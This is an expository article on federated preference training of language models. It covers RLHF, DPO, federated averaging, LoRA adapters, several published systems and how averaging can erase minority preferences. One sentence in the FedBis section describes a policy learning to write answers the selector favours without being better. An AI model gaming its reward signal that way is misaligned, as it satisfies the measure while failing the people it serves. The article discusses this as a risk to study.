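# Federated preference training of language models and the limits of a single global preference model

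## Preference data, reward models and federated learning

Federated preference training methods fit a language model to people's judgments of its answers while the records of those judgments stay with the people or institutions that made them. They combine preference training with federated learning. Developers use preference training to make a raw language model into a usable assistant, by turning comparisons between answers into a training signal. In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train copies of one model on their own data, and a central server then combines the copies without seeing the data.

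A client can be a single person or a large group. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats each of 34 human annotators as a client, while *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) makes each client a group of respondents to the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. Hospitals and law firms would fall somewhere between. Federated learning determines where these clients' preference data are stored, but it leaves open the harder problem of what the shared model should do when one client likes an answer that another dislikes.

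### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer somebody preferred. Developers collect these comparisons because people can often judge between two answers more easily than they can write an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

To learn from such records one needs an account of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the two rewards:

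$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability of preferring answer A to answer B is the sigmoid of A's reward minus B's. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 for A gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

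A reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$. Developers train it on many preference pairs by minimizing

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other, and it grows as the order goes wrong. Nothing in either formula identifies the person who made the choice. There is one reward function for everybody, and if two annotators disagree, the model can account for it only as randomness in human choice. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object to exactly this: fitting the "average" preference treats human variation as noise when it is information.

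The next stage trains the language model itself. In this role the literature calls it a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

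This problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The coefficient $\beta$ therefore strongly affects how far the best policy departs from the reference model. If answer A's reward is 1 higher than answer B's, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

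Rafailov and colleagues ran the solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, that term cancels, and what remains is a loss in the policy alone. This is direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

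DPO shifts probability, relative to the reference model, towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The training step is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. DPO simplifies training because it needs no separate reward model and no sampling of answers during training. It still has the same objective as RLHF, including the single reward function.

### One round of federated averaging

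In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google developed federated learning with phones in mind. Text typed on phones would be excellent training data for a keyboard, but it includes passwords and private messages. Their algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), leaves the text on the phone and works in rounds.

A round opens with a broadcast: the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current global model. Each of these clients runs several steps of ordinary training on its own data, which changes its copy, and uploads the result. The server then takes a weighted average of the copies:

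$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the weights of client $k$'s copy after local training, $n_k$ is the number of examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total across clients. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$. If three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 preference pairs, their copies count for 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the average. The clients may train a reward model, some other small model of their choices, or the policy itself, and the averaging is the same in each case.

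Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not generally produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. The averaged model performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either original model. The server therefore broadcasts the current model at the start of every round, so that all clients train from the same weights.

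Weighting clients by dataset size gives the same objective as pooling their data. If $F_k(w)$ is the average loss on client $k$'s data, then $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w)$ is the average loss over all the examples. When every client takes part and takes a single gradient step on all its data, a round of FedAvg equals one gradient step on the pooled data. Taking more local steps cut the number of communication rounds in McMahan and colleagues' experiments by a factor of 10 to 100. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) explains that more local steps also make the clients' copies of the model drift further apart before the server averages them.

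Large language models are awkward to send back and forth like this. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, put the transfer for a model of 70 billion parameters at about 280 gigabytes per client per round. Clients therefore normally train and send a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for cheap fine-tuning. Their method freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

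$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number such as 4 or 8. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the adapted model is initially identical to the original. Jiang and Sarkar (2026) calculate in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* that a rank-8 adapter for a 768 by 768 matrix has 12,288 parameters, about 2 per cent of the 589,824 in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues adapted two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, at rank 4 and cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

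Jiang and Sarkar's own system reverses the usual arrangement. Each client keeps its adapter, which holds its particular preferences, and uploads the changes to the base weights. This doesn't reduce communication, but their model has only 82 million parameters, so a full upload is practical.

### Different prompts and opposite labels

Clients' data can differ even when the clients agree on how to label it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes covariate shift, where the inputs vary between clients but everyone would label a given input the same way. For example, people's handwriting may slant differently when they write the same word. In concept shift, different clients give the same input different labels, and the survey lists personal preference as a cause.

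Kim and colleagues built a set of paired answers, one at elementary level and the other at PhD level. For the prompt "How does a vaccine work?", the elementary answer might say that the body practises on a harmless piece of a germ, while the advanced one might discuss antigen presentation and memory cells. If one client is a primary-school teacher and another is an immunologist, they may prefer different answers.

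In the first case, the teacher has asked only about vaccines and the immunologist only about income tax, and each would agree with the other's choices. Training may be slow because the two copies of the reward model learn about different topics between rounds of averaging. But a single reward function can correctly predict both clients' preferences for every pair of responses, and neither client loses anything when the server finds it.

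If the teacher and the immunologist both judge the vaccine pair, the teacher prefers the elementary answer and the immunologist prefers the advanced one. No single pair of reward scores can match both preferences, because each requires a different answer to have the higher reward. If the two clients carry equal weight, a Bradley-Terry model fits their judgments best by scoring the answers equally, which gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. In DPO, the two clients' first training steps on this pair, taken while the policy still equals the reference, are exactly equal and opposite. More comparisons of the same sort from the same two people would not help. This disagreement is about reading level rather than values, but opposite preferences between two answers about euthanasia would produce the same arithmetic.

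Opposite labels can also come from misclicks or missing context rather than conflicting preferences. If the teacher's prompt had read "Explain to a class of eight-year-olds how a vaccine works", the immunologist might well have chosen the elementary answer too. The reward depends on the prompt, so adding the missing context can remove the disagreement. Preference heterogeneity here means that clients would still judge the same answers differently after accounting for mistakes and missing context.

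According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, training one global model may be appropriate when clients would give the same input the same label, and the problem is then at least well specified. When clients would label the same input differently, some form of personalization may be essential.

In real data, both the instructions and the preferences vary across clients, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*. Experiments often vary both as well. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar divided pairs from two public datasets unevenly among five simulated clients, some with mostly assistant dialogues and some with mostly Reddit answers, and described the outcome as genuine preference heterogeneity. But the clients had different prompts as well as labels from different sources, so the split cannot show how much of any difficulty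 came from conflicting preferences. Kim and colleagues' synthetic dataset provides a cleaner test of such conflict. It has 40 simulated clients in four groups, with opposite tastes in reading level and humour that the experimenters fixed in advance.

There is little doubt that people outside such simulations disagree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the preferences of 15,000 people, with representative samples from five countries, varied significantly more than the responses of 21 leading language models.

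### Why keep the preference data where they are

The case for federated preference training starts with privacy. A preference record contains the user's prompt as well as their choice, and people ask language models questions they would not ask a stranger. Wu and colleagues argue that most users will not share such records, and that training on them without explicit consent may breach the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation or California's Consumer Privacy Act. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar extend the argument to institutions. A clinician's rating of a diagnostic answer can contain patient information protected by HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and a lawyer's rating can reflect privileged deliberation.

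Jiang, Liu and Sarkar say that compliance depends on consent, de-identification, contracts and the jurisdiction. On that reading, the law makes central collection risky and laborious in many settings but does not forbid it. Federated training does not remove every concern either, because the uploads derive from the private data. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that with some simple models, an update reveals exactly which words a user typed.

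Jiang, Liu and Sarkar also argue that central annotation over-represents English-speaking, Western and high-income people. In their view, a rural hospital in Kenya or a legal clinic in Bangladesh could join a federated system without giving up control of its data, and the broader coverage would make the shared model better calibrated.

Joining a federation adds a hospital's preference pairs to the training objective, but FedAvg weights each client by the number of pairs it holds. If the hospital holds 200 pairs and the other clients hold 19,800 between them, the hospital's weight is 1 per cent. FedAvg minimizes the pooled loss, so a developer who federates and changes nothing else changes who holds the data but not whose preferences count. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) states that a server that trains one language model to give one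 response per prompt is optimizing for an aggregate of its clients' preferences.

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar consider the objection that conflicting preferences cannot be meaningfully aggregated. They accept it as a criticism of FedAvg and turn instead to personalized adapters, mixtures of policies and steerable models. They also reply, fairly, that collecting the data centrally does not remove the disagreement and typically settles it in favour of the majority.

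### Three meanings of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic, any of which could replace a single averaged preference as the target. Each would lead a model to respond quite differently to a question such as "Should my town ban cars from its centre?" in a town where 60 per cent of people say yes and 40 per cent say no.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive though inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. Asked about the cars, such a model presents the case for each side. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance.

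Under steerable pluralism, a model takes an attribute along with the question, such as a value, a school of thought or a culture, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalization as a form of steerable pluralism in which the attribute is the individual user. It is difficult to decide which attributes to allow, and a broad label risks stereotyping the people it covers.

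A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. Asked many times, it would favour the ban about 60 per cent of the time. This suits researchers who use a model in place of survey respondents, and it is easy to score by comparing the model's distribution of answers with the population's. It is less useful to the resident who asks once and gets only one side. The model also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and someone has to choose the population.

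A client that wants answers suited to its own preferences needs a steerable model. A system can also combine steerability with matching a group's distribution of answers. In Srewa and colleagues' system, a small model uses a few of a group's past answers to predict how the group's choices will be distributed across the options of a new question. The model is steered to the group by those past answers, and its score depends on matching the group's distribution.

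Ordinary RLHF does not explicitly aim for any of the three kinds of pluralism, though users may reward an answer that covers several views. Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that standard alignment reduces distributional pluralism. The thesis *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* finds that current instruction tuning makes models worse at matching distributions and at steering to subjective judgments. It also introduces Spectrum Tuning, a training method that improves both instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism.

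The formulas for RLHF show one way pluralism can be lost. Suppose the reference model is evenly split between yes and no on the car ban, and the reward model has learned the town's 60 to 40 preference perfectly. The reward gap between yes and no is then $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, and the best policy multiplies the even odds by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 1, the policy answers yes 60 per cent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the policy answers yes 98 per cent of the time.

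## What clients train and what they send to the server

Federated preference systems differ mainly in how much of the training the clients do themselves. In the most demanding design, clients train the language model on their own preference pairs and upload the changes. In a second, they train a selector, a model that picks which of two answers its clients would prefer, and the server uses it to train the language model. In a third, clients train a small predictor of their own choices and afterwards only score answers that the server sends them. These designs require very different amounts of resources. They also merge the clients' preferences at different points, after which the server cannot separate them.

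| What clients train | What they upload | What the server ends with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | Changes to the policy, every round | A finished policy | Every client runs and trains a full language model |
| A selector | Changes to the selector, every round | A selector, and then a policy trained on its choices | The server generates and labels its own answers |
| A preference predictor | Changes to the predictor, and later a score for each answer | A policy, and each group's separate scores | Groups stay available while the policy trains |

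### Sending changes to the policy

The most direct method uses the DPO loss in federated averaging. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this FedDPO in *OpenFedLLM*. Their server starts with an instruction-tuned language model and attaches a LoRA adapter to it. In each round, it sends the current adapter to two of five clients. Each client trains the adapter for ten steps with the DPO loss, on batches of 32 of its own preference pairs, and uploads the result. The server then averages the uploaded adapters, and after 100 rounds it has a single policy. The reference model in the loss is the original instruction-tuned model, which is fixed and the same for every client.

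Clients upload an adapter with 4.194 million parameters, compared with 6,738 million in the language model, so an upload takes about 17 megabytes at 32-bit precision. In their vision paper of November 2026, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar put a rank-16 adapter on a model of this size at about 168 million parameters, but they also give a 2,000-fold saving, which would mean about 3.5 million. An adapter's size is proportional to its rank, so doubling the rank of 8 that Ye and colleagues used would give 8.4 million parameters on the same matrices.

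The heavier burden falls on the clients' hardware. Each client runs and trains a model with seven billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues used an A100, a data-centre graphics card, even after compressing the frozen weights to 8 bits. A hospital could buy an A100, but phones have no comparable hardware.

Averaging adapters also introduces an error. An adapter changes the model by the product $BA$, but the server averages $B$ and $A$ separately, and the product of the averages is generally not the average of the products. As an extreme example, suppose the matrices are single numbers, and one client sends $B=1$, $A=1$ while another sends $B=-1$, $A=-1$. Both clients changed the model by $BA=1$, but the averaged adapter has $B=0$ and $A=0$, so it doesn't change the model. The error should normally be far smaller than this because clients start each round from the same adapter and take only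 a few steps.

Ye and colleagues tested FedDPO on two public preference datasets, which they split at random among five clients. On UltraFeedback, which emphasizes helpfulness, FedDPO raised the model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, from 4.05 to 4.52. A client training alone reached 4.35. On HH-RLHF, which also covers harmlessness, FedDPO raised the model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 16 per cent to 39 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the lone client. The lone client had only about a fifth of the data, so FedDPO's advantage over it mostly shows that more data helps. A random split gives every client the same mixture of preferences, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when clients disagree, which Ye and colleagues list as an open problem.

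With DPO, the preferences go straight into the training loss. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *FedRLHF*, have each client keep an explicit reward function instead:

$$R_k(s,a)=R_k^0(s,a)+\lambda H_k(s,a)$$

For a language model, $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is what the model writes next. $R_k^0$ is a reward for basic competence at the task, such as writing fluently, $H_k$ is client $k$'s own feedback, and $\lambda$ sets how much the feedback counts. In each round a client samples text from its copy of the policy, scores it with its own reward, takes several steps of reinforcement learning, and uploads the resulting change in the policy. The server adds the average of these changes to the global policy. Clients now have to generate text as well as learn from it. Without an adapter, each update is as large as the model, which would be roughly 550 megabytes for the GPT-2 model in the experiments,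 with its about 137 million parameters.

Fan and colleagues' language experiment simulated five film-review platforms with about 10,000 IMDb reviews each. A sentiment classifier replaced human feedback, and each platform weighted its score against fluency, with sentiment weights ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. Over five rounds the average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68, and after about 1,500 samples it exceeded that of a model trained centrally on the pooled data. This comparison used a single random seed. The platforms differed only in how they weighted sentiment relative to fluency, so no two had opposite preferences.

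Fan and colleagues also state that global performance falls as the weight on human feedback rises. In their experiments it went up over the rounds. The fall comes from a theorem:

$$J_g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k^0(\pi_k)\;-\;C\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{P_k}$$

$J_g$ is the global policy's average reward across the $K$ clients, $J_k^0(\pi_k)$ is the reward client $k$ gets from its own adapted policy $\pi_k$, and $P_k$ is the KL divergence between that adapted policy and the global one. As $\lambda$ grows, $P_k$ can grow as $\lambda^2$, so the penalty on the right grows at least in proportion to $\lambda$. This weakens the guarantee, but the guarantee is only a lower bound, and actual performance may stay well above it. Both rewards also leave out human feedback, so a policy that gives up some fluency for something users like better would count as worse.

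The theorem's bound on $P_k$ depends on how strongly feedback pulls each client's policy, not on whether the clients are pulled in different directions. A higher $\lambda$ would therefore weaken the guarantee just as much for five clients with identical preferences as for five that disagree. The closest the experiments come to measuring a downside is the platform with weight 0.9, whose sentiment reward rose the most while its fluency reward noticeably fell.

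### Several objectives on one client

A client's own goals can conflict, for example when the most helpful answer to a question is also a risky one. Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues (2025), in *FIRM*, give every client one reward model for each objective. A client computes a separate training direction, or gradient, for helpfulness and for harmlessness. It could send both to the server, but with $M$ objectives this multiplies the upload by $M$. FIRM has the client combine them first, using weights $\lambda_j$ that add up to 1 and minimize

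$$\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lambda_j g_j\Big\|^2+\beta\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lambda_j^2$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient for objective $j$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO.) The first term finds a direction that improves all the objectives together where one exists. The client updates its adapter in that direction and, after several such steps, uploads one adapter, which the server averages as usual.

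Without the second term, a little noise can make clients choose very different weights. Suppose the two gradients point the same way, with length 1.00 for helpfulness and 1.01 for harmlessness. The rule selects the shortest weighted combination, so it puts all the weight on helpfulness. If random sampling reverses the two lengths on another client, that client puts all the weight on harmlessness. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the first client splits the weight about 60 to 40 in favor of helpfulness and the second does the reverse, which makes their updates much easier to average.

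Nourzad and colleagues saw the same instability in training. With two clients and no second term, the clients' weights drifted apart, harmlessness stayed low, and helpfulness levelled off near 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a test with eight clients and a one-billion-parameter language model, FIRM did as well as or better than a method that resolves the conflict on the server.

This does not resolve conflicts between clients. A client that valued harmlessness far more than the others could shift its own weights towards harmlessness, but the server would still average that client's adapter with the rest. Nourzad and colleagues gave half the clients a different reward model, with little effect on the outcome, but both reward models measured helpfulness. They leave personalized alignment to future work.

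### Reference drift

DPO further complicates federated training because its loss depends on a reference model as well as on the policy. If clients hold different reference models, they train the same policy towards different targets, which Jiang and colleagues call reference drift.

Drift between clients' reference models can give them different training targets even when their preferences are identical. Suppose two clients each prefer answer A to answer B 73 per cent of the time, and $\beta$ in the DPO loss is 1. The ideal policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by about 2.7. If one client's reference model gives the answers even odds, its target is 2.7 to 1. If the other's gives A odds of 3 to 1, its target is 8.2 to 1. The server would average the two updates as if the clients had different preferences.

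The illustration in the vision paper is less convincing, because the stall it describes comes from the clients' disagreement, not from their different reference models. Two clients have opposite preferences on one pair of answers, and each has a reference model that leans towards its own favourite. Their updates cancel, and Jiang and colleagues write that this would not happen if the reference models were the same. But the teacher's and the immunologist's updates also cancelled, and they shared a reference model. Giving two such clients different reference models makes each update somewhat larger and leaves the sum near zero.

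The original FedDPO avoids drift because all clients use the same fixed reference throughout. Drift would occur if clients refreshed their references from their own local models, or if some clients missed an update. To address this, Jiang and colleagues propose the synchronized reference update, in which the server sends out the current global policy every few rounds and all clients adopt it as their new reference. This adds little communication because clients already download the global policy.

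But moving the reference also lets the policy move further from its starting point with each reset. In the example of the town's car ban, with $\beta$ at 1, one complete stage of training took an evenly split model to 60 per cent yes. If that policy becomes the reference and training runs to completion again, the odds of a yes rise from 1.5:1 to 2.25:1, and the policy answers yes 69 per cent of the time. After five stages the figure is 88 per cent, even though nobody in the town has changed their mind. Real resets come before training has finished, so the effect would be slower, but it would still favour the majority.

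Jiang and colleagues tested synchronization on a very small scale, with five clients, 120 preference pairs and a 16-million-parameter model that had not been pretrained. Without synchronization, the federated run ended with a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, close to the 0.693 of a policy that has learned nothing. Synchronizing every four rounds lowered the loss to about 0.62, while central training reached 0.42.

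The best distributed result, about 0.55, came from a version without a server, in which each client exchanged models with its neighbours and kept its original reference throughout. When these clients periodically reset their references to an average of their neighbours' models, training stalled. The comparison of losses is uncertain, however, because a reset makes the policy equal to its reference, which returns the loss on every pair to 0.693. So far there is more support for Ye and colleagues' single frozen reference than for synchronized updates.

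### Sending a selector

A client can influence the policy without training it. In FedBis, proposed by Wu and colleagues, clients train a selector that can be much smaller than the language model. Each client asks questions as usual, receives two answers to each from the language model, and records which one it prefers. It then trains its copy of the selector to predict these choices. The client enters each pair twice, once in each order, so that the selector does not learn to favour whichever answer comes first.

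The selector is a language model that can output only the letter A or B. It reads both answers at once and chooses one. A reward model would have to score the two answers separately, and during training the client would have to keep the calculations for both in memory. Wu and colleagues chose the selector mainly to avoid this.

In the summarization experiment, the server sampled 5 of 53 clients in each of 500 rounds and averaged their LoRA adapters, ending with a single selector. The remaining steps didn't involve the clients. The server had the language model generate several answers to each of the server's own prompts, then used the selector to pick the better answer in every pair (four answers give six pairs). It then ran ordinary DPO on these artificial preference pairs. The server never received the clients' prompts or choices, although the uploads can still leak some information.

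The clients in this experiment were the workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts for a public dataset. The largest client had 12,985 preference pairs and the smallest had one. Wu and colleagues measured how often an automatic judge preferred the trained model's summary to one written by a person, over 6,553 posts:

| Training | Selector | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw model) | None | 67.27% | 76.79% |
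| FedAvg fine-tuning without DPO | None | 28.66% | 28.23% |
| FedDPO | None | 49.03% | 77.02% |
| FedBis | Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 86.69% | 89.63% |
| FedBis | Gemma, 2 billion | 77.34% | 86.22% |
| FedBis | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 82.56% | 91.87% |

FedBis beat the raw model in every case, and on Gemma-2B the smallest selector worked best. FedDPO made Gemma-2B much worse and barely changed LLaMA-2-7B.

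A plausible explanation, according to Wu and colleagues, is that FedDPO trained the model on summaries from the clients' dataset, which were unlike anything the model would have written. Training it to prefer one unfamiliar summary over another may do little to improve its own summaries. In FedBis, the model being trained generates both answers in each pair, so the preferred answer is always one it could plausibly have produced.

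Wu and colleagues' explanation is reasonable but untested, since no experiment changed only the source of the answers. FedBis also had 42,782 extra prompts on the server, while FedDPO had none. Ye and colleagues' FedDPO improved its model on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from a range of other language models, so unfamiliar answers are not always harmful. The mismatch is also partly a product of the experiment, because in the deployment that Wu and colleagues describe, clients would compare answers from the model that the server wants to improve. If their explanation is right, FedDPO should do better there.

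The second experiment, on question answering, supports a smaller advantage for FedBis. It used 200 clients and preferences taken from votes on Reddit answers, and GPT-4 compared each model's responses with GPT-4's own. Gemma-2B's win rate was 2.40 per cent for the raw model, 3.28 per cent with FedDPO and between 3.66 and 4.58 per cent with FedBis. For LLaMA-2-7B, the win rate was 4.98 per cent with FedDPO and at most 5.25 per cent with FedBis. That gap is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 0.3 points on each score.

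As DPO continues, the policy may also learn to write responses that the selector picks but that are no better, and Wu and colleagues warn that quality can then fall significantly. They reported results from the best saved checkpoint in each run, which would hide a late decline. Their other system, FedBiscuit, trains several selectors on groups of similar clients, partly to make it harder for the policy to get its responses picked without improving them.

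The labelling step discards information about disagreement between clients. The selector gives each answer a probability, but the server records only which answer scored higher. If a selector has correctly learned that 60 per cent of clients prefer one kind of answer, the server will label every such pair in that answer's favour, and the other 40 per cent's preferences will be lost before DPO begins. This would matter a great deal for the car ban, but it hardly mattered for the summaries, because the workers who labelled them met from time to time to agree on standards.

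### Predicting a group's answers from a few examples

The systems described so far produce a policy or selector that takes no input specifying whose preferences to follow. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) built a predictor that takes some of a group's past answers as input and adjusts its predictions to that group. They trained it centrally, and it later became the core of the federated system PluralLLM.

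Their data come from opinion surveys. GlobalOpinionQA, in the form they used, has 2,554 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology, with answers from people in 14 countries. OpinionQA has 500 questions, with answers from 22 demographic groups in the United States. Training uses the share of each group that chose each option. Suppose 10 per cent of a country's respondents call their economy very good, 40 per cent somewhat good, 35 per cent somewhat bad and 15 per cent very bad. This question becomes four training examples, one for each option. In each, the input $x$ is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the question and the option, and the target $y$ is that option's share, such as 0.40.

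A training step begins with a randomly chosen group. The program splits the group's examples at random into a context and a set of targets, keeping all the options of a question on the same side. The predictor, a small transformer, receives the context with its answers and the targets without them, and tries to fill in the missing shares. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(y_i^g \mid x_{1:m}^g,\,y_{1:m}^g,\,x_i^g\big)\right]$$

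where $g$ is the group, $m$ is the number of examples in the context, and $n$ is the group's total. The size of the context changes from step to step, so the predictor has to cope with both a few known answers and many. Since it sees a different group each time, memorizing one country's opinions does not help it much. It has to learn how answers to some questions bear on answers to others.

Survey answers have no natural order, so Zhao, Dang and Grover removed the part of the transformer that records position. The prediction for each target can use the context but not the other targets. The program then rescales the predictions so that the shares for each question add up to 1. For a new group, the predictor needs some of that group's answers as context but no further training. On average it beat the best alternative by 7.1 per cent on OpinionQA and 8.4 per cent on GlobalOpinionQA. The alternatives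 included describing the group in a prompt and training a separate reward model for that group.

### Sending scores

PluralLLM trains the same predictor by federated averaging, and each training group uploads a new version of it in every round. Srewa and colleagues trained on 60 per cent of the groups and tested on the other 40 per cent, so the results show how well the predictor adapts to groups it was not trained on. They left training a language model to later work.

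*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) freezes the trained predictor and gives each group a copy. The server samples answers from its policy and sends them to every group. Each group feeds the predictor a few of its own survey answers, gets a prediction for the question, and scores the policy's answer by how closely it matches that prediction. The group returns only the scores. The server combines them into one reward for each answer and updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It then repeats the process with new answers.

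In the main task, the policy must state how opinion is spread over the options of a survey question. If it answers 50 per cent yes and 50 per cent no, a group whose predictor gives an even split returns a high score, and one whose predictor gives 90 to 10 returns a low score. In another task, the policy ranks the options. The predictor can in principle score any text, because its input is a language model's representation of a question and an answer, but these experiments cover only multiple-choice questions, which are narrower than ordinary conversation.

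Once the predictor is ready, sending scores for 1,000 answers takes about 4 kilobytes, compared with 17 megabytes for a FedDPO adapter. A group needs enough computing power to run a small predictor and the language model that prepares its inputs, but it trains nothing. However, the groups must stay available throughout policy training, because every new batch of answers needs new scores. With FedBis, they could leave once the selector was finished.

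Sending scores also keeps the groups' preferences separate for longer. FedDPO merges preferences when the server averages weights, and FedBis merges them in the selector. With scores, the server receives a separate number from every group for every answer and can decide how to combine them, so it can protect a group that the policy serves badly. But the server can also see each group's preferences quite directly from these scores, so this design gives up some of the privacy that motivated it.

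The scores also depend on the predictor, because Srewa and colleagues use its output in place of the groups' real survey answers during training. If it predicts a group's answers incorrectly, the policy will learn the error, and the group's scores will be higher than they should be.

### Comparing rounds with epochs

Srewa and colleagues report that PluralLLM's predictor converged 46 per cent faster than a centrally trained one, at round 634 compared with epoch 1,180. They count a run as converged when it comes within 95 per cent of its final loss. PluralLLM's average alignment score for the unseen groups was also about 4 per cent higher, and the two methods' scores were about equally even across groups.

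A PluralLLM round takes more computation than a central epoch. In a round, every group makes six passes over its own data, while in a central epoch the program goes through the groups in turn and updates the predictor once on each. By round 634, each group had therefore made 3,804 passes, compared with 1,180 in the central run. Federated training took about three times as much total computation.

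The federated run might still take less time, because its groups make those 3,804 passes in parallel, while the central run makes its updates one after another. If 8 of the 14 countries were training groups, the central run would have made about 9,400 updates in sequence by epoch 1,180. But the federated run has to send the predictor back and forth 634 times, which central training avoids. Which run finishes first depends on the network and the slowest client.

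The 46 per cent figure is thus weak evidence about efficiency. Each run was also measured against a different endpoint, since the definition uses that run's final loss. The extra passes could also explain the better alignment score, and a fair test would give both versions the same number of passes. The experiment does show, over four random seeds, that a predictor of this kind can learn from separated groups without visible loss of quality.

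### From simulations to real clients

None of the systems described here has been reported in production. Researchers simulated the clients by dividing public datasets or surveys among them. Fan and colleagues ran all their clients on a single consumer graphics card, and Jiang and colleagues present their small test as a demonstration, "not as evidence of deployment readiness". In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues wrote that virtually all progress in preference training had relied on collecting the data centrally.

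Ye and colleagues expect that institutions can adopt federated training first, since a hospital or company can supply a suitable graphics card and a steady connection. Phones have less memory and computing power, and they often go offline during a round. FedBis is less demanding, but even its smallest selector has half a billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues trained it on an A100.

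## How averaging under-represents minority clients

Minority clients lose influence at two points in federated preference training. First, the server's averaging often gives their preferences less weight than their numbers would suggest. Policy training then converts that weight into the share of the model's answers that reflect those preferences, and with ordinary settings a minority's share is close to zero.

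### From a reward gap to a share of the answers

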